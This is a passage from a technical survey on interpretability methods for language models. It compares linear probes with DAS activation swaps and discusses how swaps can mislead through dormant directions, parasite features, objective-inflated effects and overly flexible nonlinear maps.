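In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, an undated blog post marked as work in progress, Ransome swaps activations in a probe's subspace and in a swap-trained one at the same place, which the date study didn't do. The post examines how Qwen3-14B keeps track of people. In the prompts, two to six people in a restaurant each fill a container with a different drink, and a question asks about one of them. Earlier research had found that models give each person an index based on order of appearance, then use the index to look up facts about them.

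Ransome trained linear probes to read the index from the tokens of the names, and they were right 98% of the time. The three main directions of the probes' weights defined a subspace in which the indices formed a neat curve. Swapping that subspace between two people's names had no effect on the model's answer at any layer tested, though it should have made the model answer with the other person's drink. Ransome then trained a three-dimensional subspace to produce that change, using prompts with random names and drinks. On 64 new prompts, swapping the trained subspace changed the answer as expected 86% of the time.

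The prompt's final colon, where the model looks up the answer, gave a less extreme result:

| Place | Probe accuracy | Swap of the probe's three directions | Swap-trained, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 98% | 0% | 86% |
| Final colon | 98% | 60% | 88% |

The 60% came mostly from cases where the inserted index belonged to the first or second person. The trained subspace worked more evenly across positions. When Ransome plotted activations in that subspace, the indices looked jumbled until the prompts were grouped by how many people they mentioned. Within each group the indices lay along a clear curve, but the curve's shape differed between groups. A linear probe can't easily use a curve whose shape changes, whereas DAS requires only that the swap work.

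That explanation fits the colon better than the names, where the probe's subspace already contained a neat curve. For the names, it is more likely that the model has more than one copy of the index and that the probe found one that later layers don't read at that point, as in Case 3.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes. Their 98% accuracy came from all of their weights, but the swap used only three directions, and at the colon the probes evidently relied on more. With up to six indices, the weights may span five or six dimensions, so swapping the whole span would have been a better test. Ransome's formula also has no stated requirement that the trained directions be unit vectors at right angles, so the swap may have stretched the source's contribution. And *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes an illusion in which a trained swap succeeds by a route the model doesn't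 normally use.

A subspace can control a model without being trained on swaps. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) began with linear concept erasure, which uses labels rather than the model's answers. They designed their measure of the information in a subspace to account for features that merely correlate with the concept. Erasure removed most of the information about whether a verb should be singular or plural, and about some of the more complex sentiment concepts in a set of restaurant reviews. For at least one concept in two language models, they could then use its subspace to precisely control the corresponding property of the next word.

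This agrees with CausalGym, where swaps along a probe's direction also changed grammatical answers. Probe directions may work well for grammatical number because it directly affects which word comes next, so later layers are likely to use the direction along which it is most visible. A date affects the answer only through a calculation. The near-perpendicular result for dates therefore doesn't generalize to every concept, and the practical test of a given probe is whether swapping along its direction changes the answer as expected.

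### A probe inside a causal subspace

The comparisons so far have used causal experiments to check probes. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) instead uses probes to check a causal experiment. It applies DAS to arithmetic verification, in which a model must judge whether a statement such as "23 + 45 = 68" is true. In three instruction-tuned language models, DAS found a subspace that could steer wrong judgments towards the right ones. On its own, this result suggests that the subspace represents whether the statement is true.

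When tested on new examples, a probe trained on the activations inside the subspace to predict whether a statement was true did no better than chance, while a probe trained on the same activations to predict the model's answer was right every time. The subspace therefore encoded the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

The swap couldn't distinguish a subspace that holds the model's verdict from one that holds the truth. Suppose the model wrongly judges "23 + 45 = 68" to be false. Inserting the subspace's value from a statement that the model judges to be true changes its answer to "true", which is correct. Swapping a subspace that held the truth would produce the same change. If the model never made mistakes, its verdict and the truth would always agree, and no probe could separate them either, so the test needs examples on which the model is wrong.

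The first probe's chance-level accuracy also implies that the model's verdicts on those examples had almost no relation to the truth. If the model had been right on 80% of them, the probe could have reached about 80% from the verdict alone. The model was either guessing or leaning towards one answer, and the study's description of the subspace as encoding "prediction bias" fits the second possibility. On problems that the models judge reliably, a truth probe would succeed in the same subspace, but this would not show that the subspace holds more than the verdict.

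Reasoning step by step before answering improved the models' accuracy by bypassing the subspace, which is further evidence that the models did not determine the truth there.

The check resembles the one Geiger and colleagues used on BERT, where a second rotation inside the entailment subspace showed that it stored two words. A probe takes less work because it needs no further swaps. Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, but that is less of a concern here because a swap has already shown that the subspace affects the answer. The probe tests whether the subspace holds the concept it is named after. A researcher can list the variables that would produce the same counterfactual labels (the truth, the verdict, the word "true" itself) and find examples on which they differ. If the probe fails to decode the supposed concept, that is strong evidence against the name, unless the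 concept is present in a nonlinear form. Success is weaker evidence for the name, because the subspace could hold a different variable from which the concept can be worked out.

### Recognizing wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs

If a probe relies on a direction that is only correlated with what the model uses, the correlation may break when the inputs change. A causally located variable should then predict the model's behavior more reliably. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer questions correctly, first on familiar kinds of input and then on altered ones.

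The five tasks were indirect object identification, the price-range questions that Wu and colleagues gave to Alpaca, RAVEL, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and an instruction-following task called UnlearnHP. The alterations kept the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. They included replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign, adding typing errors, changing the language, rephrasing the prompt and inserting distracting text.

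The methods fall into three groups. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. Another trains a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, using activations from one of three places: the last token of the prompt, a location unrelated to the task's variables, or the location where DAS found a variable from the causal model. The third group uses the variable itself. The main method there, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

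1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly, and use DAS to find the subspace that holds the variable.
2. Run the model on a new question and save the contents of that subspace.
3. Insert them into several of the collected questions, one at a time.
4. Count how often the model gives the answer that the causal model predicts.

In indirect object identification, for instance, the variable is the position of the name the model should output. If the correct answer to the new sentence is its second name, the model should now answer each collected sentence with that sentence's second name. If the results are inconsistent, the model probably didn't compute the variable properly for the new sentence, and its answer is suspect.

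Value probing, a simpler related method, trains a classifier to predict the variable's value from the subspace and treats an uncertain prediction as a sign of error.

The scores measure how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows plain averages of the published scores.

| Method | Familiar inputs (5 tasks) | Altered inputs (10 settings) |
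|---|---|---|
| Confidence (first tokens of the answer) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, unrelated location | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Probe, last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe, location found by DAS | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | best in 8 of 10 settings |

The probe at the last token is almost as good as the best methods on familiar inputs, but on altered inputs its score drops by 0.17, to about the level of the model's own confidence. When the names in indirect object identification were changed to another language, the probe scored 0.607, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.997. When the sentences were rephrased, the probe fell to 0.444, which is worse than guessing, because the features it had picked out suited the original sentences rather than the task.

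The cleanest comparison is between the two probes that have the same form and training labels and differ only in location. In the six altered settings for prices, indirect objects and RAVEL, the probe at the location found by DAS averaged 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the one at the last token. On MMLU and UnlearnHP the two performed almost identically, as expected if the causal variable is at the last token in those tasks. So knowing where the model uses a variable helped an ordinary probe, without swaps at test time.

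It is harder to tell where the advantage of counterfactual simulation itself comes from, because the method runs the model many extra times for each question and uses a causal model that a researcher has worked out in advance. Huang and colleagues found that it didn't beat the model's confidence on familiar MMLU questions (0.785 against 0.810), probably because the exam mixes many subjects that share little beyond the multiple-choice format. Unlike a probe for correctness, counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers.

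Huang and colleagues also checked whether subspaces with higher IIA better predict correctness. On familiar inputs they generally did, but the relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had strong effects when swapped but were poor predictors on altered inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. In a price question, for example, the model might register the price correctly and then compare it wrongly with the limits. Swapping the price's representation would work well, but that representation would not help predict the mistake. Huang and colleagues propose that, when two subspaces have similar IIA, the one that better predicts the model's errors should be preferred.

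## Swaps that work through pathways the model does not use

One test of probes in the last section was whether swapping along a probe's direction changed the answer. If it didn't, the probe had probably found something the model doesn't use. A successful swap is weaker evidence that the model does use what was swapped. A swap joins part of one activation to the rest of another, and the model may never produce that combination on a real input. Later layers still compute an answer from it, so training can find a subspace that leads to the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

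### How two unrelated directions can make a swap succeed

A swap along a single direction changes the answer only if the source and the base differ along that direction and later layers respond to changes along it. A direction the model uses for the concept has both properties. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how a direction the model does not use can also have both, by combining two other directions. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but can't affect the output. The other is a dormant direction, which has almost the same value on all real inputs but would affect the output if that value changed.

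Swapping along the disconnected direction alone does nothing because the output does not depend on it. Swapping along the dormant direction alone also does nothing, because the source and base do not differ along it. Swapping along the sum of the two can change the output, because the swap measures the difference between the source and base along the combined direction and moves the activation by that amount along both parts. The difference comes from the disconnected part, but the movement along the dormant part affects the output.

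The paper's example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h2 + h3, which always equals x. The output ignores h1, h2 is always 0, and h3 carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). Four swaps then give these results:

| Direction swapped | Activation after the swap | Output |
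|---|---|---|
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 in equal parts, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the base has a component of 0.71 along the direction and the source has 3.54. The swap adds the difference of 2.83, which raises h1 and h2 by 2 each, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%, the same as for h3. But h2 is 0 on every real input, so it never equals 2 without a swap.

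### The order of two names in GPT-2 small

The same paper looks for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task that MIB also used. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give something to someone, the model should answer "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 keep the model from repeating "John" by writing a signal at the last token that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

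The multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. An MLP is the component of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix that reduces it to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output. They make up the matrix's null space, and any direction within it is disconnected. The directions at right angles to it form the row space. Earlier research found no significant contribution from this MLP, but its activations vary with the order of the names because its input comes from the residual stream.

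The researchers trained DAS to find one direction in the MLP's 3,072 numbers and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the activation along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. A successful swap should make the model answer "John", because it reverses the signal about which name to avoid. They measured the difference between the two names' logits, the scores the model converts into probabilities. Without a swap, the difference averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for "Mary". A swap that removes 100% of the difference leaves the two names level on average, and one that removes more favors "John".

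| What the swap replaced at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: only the null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
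| Residual stream: only the part the main copying heads use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping only the MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, although swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the direction's null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself, reduced the effect to 13.5%. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that gives the strongest effect when one part is disconnected and the other dormant.

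Several checks make chance an unlikely explanation. The test prompts used names, objects, places and sentence templates that did not appear in training. Swapping 100-dimensional subspaces produced a slightly stronger effect. The researchers also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

In the residual stream, DAS found a direction that the researchers consider faithful. Every direction there is used by at least one later layer, so they took the three main copying heads as a stand-in for the later layers and removed the part of the direction that those heads don't use. Swapping along the remaining part still removed 127.5% of the logit difference. The direction that DAS found also had a cosine of 0.78 with the one to which the copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about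 0.03 for two random directions. The researchers expect fewer false results in the residual stream because it already contains everything that earlier components add at that position, whereas the signal can take other routes around an MLP activation.

The same pattern appeared in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, DAS found single directions in MLP activations that, when swapped, changed the completion of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Removing the null-space part of these directions eliminated the effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the logit difference.

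This may explain why the fact-editing method ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact being edited. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer for a chosen subject. The researchers showed that an intervention along a single direction can often approximate such an edit. When they removed the direction's null-space part, the intervention's score dropped below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, without changing a stored fact.

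### Is a null-space part a fault?

The researchers who developed DAS disagreed with this reading. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Aleksandar Makelov is the first author of the paper they answer. Geiger also became a co-author of its conference version.)

Their main argument is that it is normal for a subspace to have a null-space part. Activations vary with the input in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and these directions need not avoid the null space of the next matrix. In GPT-2 small's MLPs, the null space takes up three quarters of the dimensions. A subspace that carries a concept will therefore usually include some directions that don't affect the output. Single neurons usually will too, and researchers swap those without objection. The test used on GPT-2, which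 compares a direction's effect with the effect of its row-space part, could therefore lead researchers to reject sound directions.

Wu and colleagues apply the test to h3 in the small network, the direction that everyone agrees is right. Moving along (0, −1, 2) does not change the output 2h2 + h3, so h3's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, a swap along h3 gives 5, but a swap using the remainder gives only 1.8. The remainder keeps 20% of the effect, so the right direction appears to fail the test.

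This calculation depends on the remainder's length. The swap formula uses the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) twice, once to measure the difference and once to add it, which alone multiplies the effect by the vector's squared length, 0.2. When we rescale the remainder to length one, as a subspace swap requires, the output is 5 and the whole effect returns. According to the reply, the original code did rescale the parts and this would make the loss larger, but for this direction rescaling removes the loss.

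The rescaled test doesn't help in the small network either, because it also passes the direction that mixes h1 and h2. The output depends on only one combination of the three hidden numbers, so the row-space parts of both directions lie along the same line, (0, 2, 1). The network is too small to settle the argument about the test. In GPT-2 small the row space has up to 768 dimensions, so the row-space parts of two directions can lie along different lines.

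More generally, if the source and base differ only along a given direction, removing that direction's null-space part and rescaling the rest does not change the MLP's output after the swap. A sound direction can therefore have a large null-space part and still pass this test. Wu and colleagues are right that this part is harmless in itself, but the GPT-2 result involves more than its presence.

They also argue that one network can have several valid descriptions. In the small network, let p = h1 + h2 and q = h1 − h2. Both equal x on real inputs, and the output is p − q + h3, or x − x + x. A swap along the mixed direction changes p from 1 to 5 and leaves q at 1, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, p is a copy of the input with a real effect on the output that q normally cancels.

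*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* accepts the point for the small network, where a rotation makes the mixed direction play the role of h3. But the paper calls it implausible that real models contain such canceling pairs in every MLP between two communicating components, as its results would require. A rotation that removed the distinction in GPT-2 would also have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream that bypasses the MLP.

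The other objection is that the effect is small. The MLP directions flipped at most 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that their work on Alpaca reached an IIA of about 85% even on prompts unlike those in training. A researcher who used IIA would not have been misled in this case. In defense of the logit measure, several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half the logit difference matters, and three of them together would change the answer. The factual recall experiments answer the objection better than the GPT-2 small result does, because their swaps did change the answers.

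Wu and colleagues add that they would treat a substantiated case as interesting evidence about latent causal structure. That is reasonable if the question is what the model can be made to do, as in steering. But part of the original objection still holds if the question is where GPT-2 small normally handles the order of the names. Swapping the whole MLP activation, including whatever the learned direction measures, gives −8%, so it doesn't move the answer towards the other name. The 46.7% therefore can't measure what the MLP contributes in an ordinary run, whatever its null space looks like.

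### Parasite features

In the dormant case, one direction has no effect and the other hardly varies. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a broader problem in which the model may use both directions, but not for the concept under study.

They start from two ordinary rules of English. The gender of a subject determines the pronoun ("the man ... he", "the woman ... she"), and its number determines the verb ("the key ... is", "the keys ... are"). Now suppose a researcher proposes a false rule, that the subject's gender determines the verb:

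- The man next to the counter → is
- The woman next to the counter → are

A competent model doesn't choose between singular and plural verbs by the subject's gender. Suppose it has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues imagine an exact copy of the model with one extra neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones and has no outgoing connections. The copy gives the same outputs as the original on every input. Yet swapping activations along a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction can change the verb even when the two subjects differ only in gender.

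Suppose an activation is a pair (gender, number), where a negative number entry means singular and a positive one means plural. The man is at (−1, −1) and the woman at (1, −1), since both subjects are singular. Swapping the woman into the man along the 45-degree direction adds 1 to each entry and gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between "is" and "are". No other angle moves the number entry further. If gender were stored at ±3, the same swap would move the number entry from −1 to 2, and the model would output "are". So an ordinary DAS direction can implement the false rule if the two genders are far enough apart.

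A more flexible map doesn't need that much separation. It can measure the difference along one direction, scale it, and add it along another. If it measures the gender difference of 2 and adds it to both entries, the man's activation changes from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural.

A discriminative direction separates the activations into two groups, one above +δ and the other below −δ for some threshold δ. A steering direction makes the model behave one way whenever an activation lies beyond a positive threshold along it, and the other way beyond the matching negative threshold. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction, and the two directions are causally independent in the model.

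Sutter and colleagues don't give a full definition of causal independence, but offer two conditions that should usually be enough for it:

- Independence in the data: the two concepts are distinct and causally unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are, so a competent model should process them separately.
- Independence in the activation space: moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary that the steering direction sets.

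Neither condition is necessary, since a model may handle related concepts separately or cancel an interaction between two directions. So in practice, someone has to judge which concepts should be unrelated. This is easy for gender and verb number, but much harder for two quantities in the same calculation.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which some invertible linear map makes the model pass the swap test for any such pair of directions. The condition on distances follows from what the map has to do. It must turn the gap between the two groups, which is at least 2δ_disc, into a movement long enough to carry any activation past the opposite steering threshold. If activations extend at most ε_max along the steering direction and the threshold is δ_steer, the stretch needed is

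(ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

The map also stretches the differences between inputs of the same group, and swapping activations between such inputs shouldn't change the answer. If these inputs differ by at most ε_spread and every activation lies at least ε_gap from the threshold, the stretched spread must be smaller than ε_gap. With the genders at ±1, the number at −1 and a threshold of 0.5, the stretch is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so two subjects of the same gender may differ by up to 0.67 along the gender direction. Tightly clustered inputs meet these conditions easily. A similar theorem covers rotations, but with stricter assumptions.

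### Gender agreement and the carry, tested

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations of DAS. Each map rotates the whole activation, applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates, and swaps the first of the two resulting coordinates. The matrix adds only four parameters to the rotation, so these maps are far less flexible than the arbitrary nonlinear maps that can fit almost any causal model. The researchers also trained ordinary one-dimensional rotations for comparison.

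The first experiment tested the false gender rule in Pythia-1B at the last token of the subject. On held-out sentences, the more flexible map made the counterfactual verb form much more likely at many layers. The ordinary rotation also had some effect but couldn't consistently align the rule with the model.

A strong swap effect doesn't by itself show that the feature is parasitic, because the model might store a real variable in a form that needs the extra flexibility. The researchers therefore mapped the two-dimensional space where the swap takes place. They moved randomly chosen test sentences to points across this space and recorded how the answer changed. In layer 4, where the effect was strongest, masculine and feminine sentences were separated along one diagonal, and singular and plural answers along the other, so the direction that distinguished the inputs was perpendicular to the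 one that changed the output. For real subject-verb agreement, at layer 2, the sentences already lay in the regions that matched their answers, and the two directions could align.

The other experiment concerned MIB's carry variable for two-digit addition, a hypothesis that researchers hold. DAS had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1 8B with randomly chosen pairs, although the model answers more than 99% of such sums correctly.

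With the extra 2 × 2 matrix, the swap became accurate, most of all at layer 20, but accuracy alone does not show that the method had found the carry. The map of the space had the same geometry as the false gender rule, with sums that do and don't carry separated along one diagonal and changes of +10 and −10 along the other. Removing both dimensions from the activation lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% (± 0.13) after removing random two-dimensional subspaces. The same discriminative direction could also change the sum by amounts other than 10, which a true carry should not do.

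The evidence against this particular carry feature is good but incomplete. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the model never uses the subspace, because later layers can sometimes compensate for missing information. The result also doesn't rule out a carry variable that the model stores nonlinearly. But removing the subspace did little harm, which suggests that the direction that adds or subtracts 10 plays little part in ordinary addition. That makes this case more like a dormant pathway than the gender example is.

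This problem can be harder to detect than the dormant case. A dormant direction is nearly constant on real inputs, so changing its value produces an unusual activation. A steering direction may be naturally active for other inputs, as the verb-number direction is for plural subjects, so a swapped activation can resemble ones the model often produces. A discriminative direction needn't lie in any null space. Later layers may use gender to choose a pronoun but ignore it when choosing a verb, so removing null-space parts won't expose the problem. Sutter and colleagues regard the dormant case as a special case of parasite features.

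### Effects larger than that of the whole activation

In GPT-2 small's residual stream, swapping the direction found by DAS removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while swapping the whole activation removed 123.6%. Swapping one part of the activation therefore had a larger effect than swapping all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* investigates how common this is and why it happens.

To a first approximation, if we split an activation into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping the parts add up to the effect of swapping everything. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Suppose the source differs from the base by Δ, and the gradient of the output measure is w. For a single direction d of length one, the effect is

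effect of d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

while the whole swap has an effect of w·Δ. The largest possible effect of a single direction is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), which exceeds the whole unless w and Δ point the same way. The best direction lies halfway between them. The tilt of 22.5 degrees that plain DAS preferred in the example with country and language has the same cause.

If w and Δ are at right angles, the whole swap has no effect, but swapping only along the direction halfway between them still changes the output. This is the dormant pathway, with Δ as the disconnected direction and w as the dormant one. The small copying network is an intermediate case. Its whole swap moves the output by 4, from 1 to 5, and swapping along the best single direction would move it by about 8.3. Swapping along the mixed direction from the table moves it by 4, the same as the whole swap.

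DAS is trained with cross-entropy, which is lower when a swap has a larger effect, so it should tend to find such directions. The study tests this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. It measures how much a swap changes the log odds of the source's answer against the base's, divided by the change from replacing the whole input with the source. The reference is the effect of copying the whole activation at a given place, because that involves no training.

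The comparison is clearest at the last token after the last layer, where copying the whole activation must produce exactly the source's output. The table shows the typical effect of one-dimensional DAS there when it is trained from the same random starting directions with different objectives.

| Training objective | Effect, where the whole swap gives 1 |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the source's answer | 1.64 to 3.00 (medians for the 14 models) |
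| Match the source's output probabilities, as in Concept DAS | 0.91 to 1.06 (medians for the 14 models) |
| Match the size of the whole swap's effect on each pair | typically within 3% of 1 |

With cross-entropy, the effect was significantly above 1 in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Changing only the objective removed most of the excess over 1, so it is largely a product of training and is weak evidence of how well the direction isolates a concept.

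Inside the network, DAS also had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six small models. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 and 90% below 0.43.

Much of the excess comes through changes in attention weights, which set how strongly a head draws on each earlier token. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a review containing the words "I cherished it". At layer 10, copying the whole activation at "cherished" had an effect of 0.09, while swapping along the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their base values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09. The DAS swap had made later tokens attend more strongly to the verb, but copying the whole activation had not.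 Across all locations, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess but preserved 90% of the effect of copying the whole activation.

The study also reinterprets CausalGym's results. DAS typically had two to three times the effect of copying the whole activation, a gap the study attributes to the training objective. It also found that the benchmark's released code passes the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After a correction, probes and difference-in-means had nearly the same effect as the whole swap on those tasks, while DAS still had a larger one. The published effects therefore understate how well probes and difference-in-means work on the affected tasks.

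*Whose Effect Is It?* recommends the following steps for any learned effect:

1. Copy the whole activation at the same place and measure the effect. Do this alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and take the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the reference, with an interval. Attribute any excess to the direction that training chose, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about that place.
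3. If the reference isn't above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

In each case, the researcher should also freeze attention to see how much of the effect depends on it. The whole procedure takes at most five swapped runs per test pair and no gradients.

The check would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, where the reference is −8%. It wouldn't flag the mixed direction in the copying network, because that direction's effect equals the reference. It would also flag the residual-stream direction, even though there is good independent evidence for it. The check therefore tests the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. It also suits pairs in which the expected answer is the source's own. In MIB's carry example, copying everything from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should give 77, while copying only the carry should give 32, so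 the whole swap isn't a direct reference for the expected change.

### What isolation losses and held-out pairs can prevent

An isolation loss, like the Iso terms in MDAS, limits a swap's extra effect when that effect comes from another attribute the researcher checks, as it did with country and language. But the loss depends only on which answers change, so it can't distinguish two pathways that produce the same answers.

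The earlier example with three numbers shows this if we add a dormant fourth number, h4, which is 0 on every real input. Suppose later layers answer country questions from the sign of h1 + 2h4, which equals h1 on real inputs, while h3 is still an unused copy of the country. If the country value is −1 in the base and +1 in the source, swapping along the direction halfway between h3 and h4 raises both by 1. The sum h1 + 2h4 goes from −1 to +1, so the country answer flips, while the language, in h2, stays the same. The swap is perfect on both Cause and Iso, although it never changes h1, the number the model normally uses.

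An isolation term could penalize the false gender rule by requiring the verb's number to stay fixed when the gender changes. But a researcher who believed the rule would expect the verb to change, and so would have no reason to add that term. The same problem arises in the addition task, where the swap is supposed to change the sum.

Held-out pairs protect better against directions that depend on accidents of the training examples than against pathways built into the model's weights. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests that the dormant effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. But a built-in pathway also works on new inputs, because a new name in a sentence still changes the disconnected direction in the same way. This is why the GPT-2 small direction kept its effect on new names and templates, and the gender map worked on held-out sentences.

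Inflated effects also carry over to prompts not used in training. On held-out templates of the indirect object task with two names, DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the effect of swapping the whole activation after the last layer in all 13 models tested. On RAVEL's test prompts, it did so in 223 of the 224 cases where any single direction could. In other tasks, a larger change of wording, with test sentences using a different construction or template from the training ones, often removed the excess because no single direction could then exceed the effect of the whole swap.

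## Flexible maps, unnatural activations and the checks that help

The misleading swaps in the last section came from rotations, or from maps with only four more parameters than a rotation. An alignment map only has to be invertible, so it can be far more flexible than these. It could be an invertible neural network, for example.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the swap test becomes empty if the map can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, some map then makes any network pass the test for any algorithm that solves the same task. (Denis Sutter is also the first author of *Parasite Features*.)

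### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this almost always holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
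4. The network has room to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The easiest example is the equality task from the section on DAS, where the answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. On this task, DAS scored at chance for the program that carries the first object's identity forward and makes all the comparisons at the end.

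Suppose the map turns each activation into a code with two parts, the identity of the first object and a label that identifies the whole input. The base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, D, E, F). Replacing the first part of the base's code with the source's gives (C, label of the base). The program would compare C with A and B with B, so the expected answer is "false".

No ordinary input has this code, because the base's label only occurs with A. The inverse map can therefore send the code to any activation not yet assigned, and by the third assumption, the later layers output "false" for at least one of these. The same construction works for every other swap. The map never runs out of activations to assign, because the inputs can be listed.

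Such a map is a lookup table that passes every test because whoever built it already knew what each swap should produce. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training could find the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs.

### What trained nonlinear maps can do

To test this in practice, they compared single neurons, rotations and invertible neural networks of different sizes. On the equality task, rotations gave the same pattern Geiger and colleagues had found, with the two equalities easy to swap in early layers and much harder to swap in the third. Nonlinear maps scored close to 100% in every layer, so the conclusion that the equalities are in the early layers depends on restricting the maps to rotations. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored above 80%.

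Accuracy for the program that carries the first object's identity stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, since other experiments suggested the identity was present in the activations.

They also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, using an algorithm with a variable for the order of the two names. Nonlinear maps could align this algorithm even with the models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. A network with random weights has no mechanism for the task, so the map must have supplied the computation.

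The 410-million-parameter Pythia model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA at almost every stage, including before training began. Smaller nonlinear maps reached 100% only later. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

One test did show that the nonlinear maps depended on the names in the training sentences. The maps generalized to new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when none of the test names had appeared in training.

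### The same problem with probes

Researchers had a similar argument about probes years earlier. A probe that is too simple can miss a concept, and one that is too powerful can learn the task itself, as Hewitt and Liang's larger probe did with random tags. Proposed solutions included Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, measuring a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe and its errors. None settled the question, and Sutter and colleagues see the same dilemma in choosing alignment maps.

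A flexible map has even more freedom than a flexible probe. A probe only makes a prediction from an activation, while a map also determines the activation that the later layers receive, so it can both compute the answer and make the network output it.

The main argument for rotations is that they are too limited to do this easily, since they can't build a lookup table. Transformer components also read the residual stream with linear operations, so it is reasonable to expect many concepts to lie along directions. The Pythia result also favors rotations, since their scores followed the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which counts against them.

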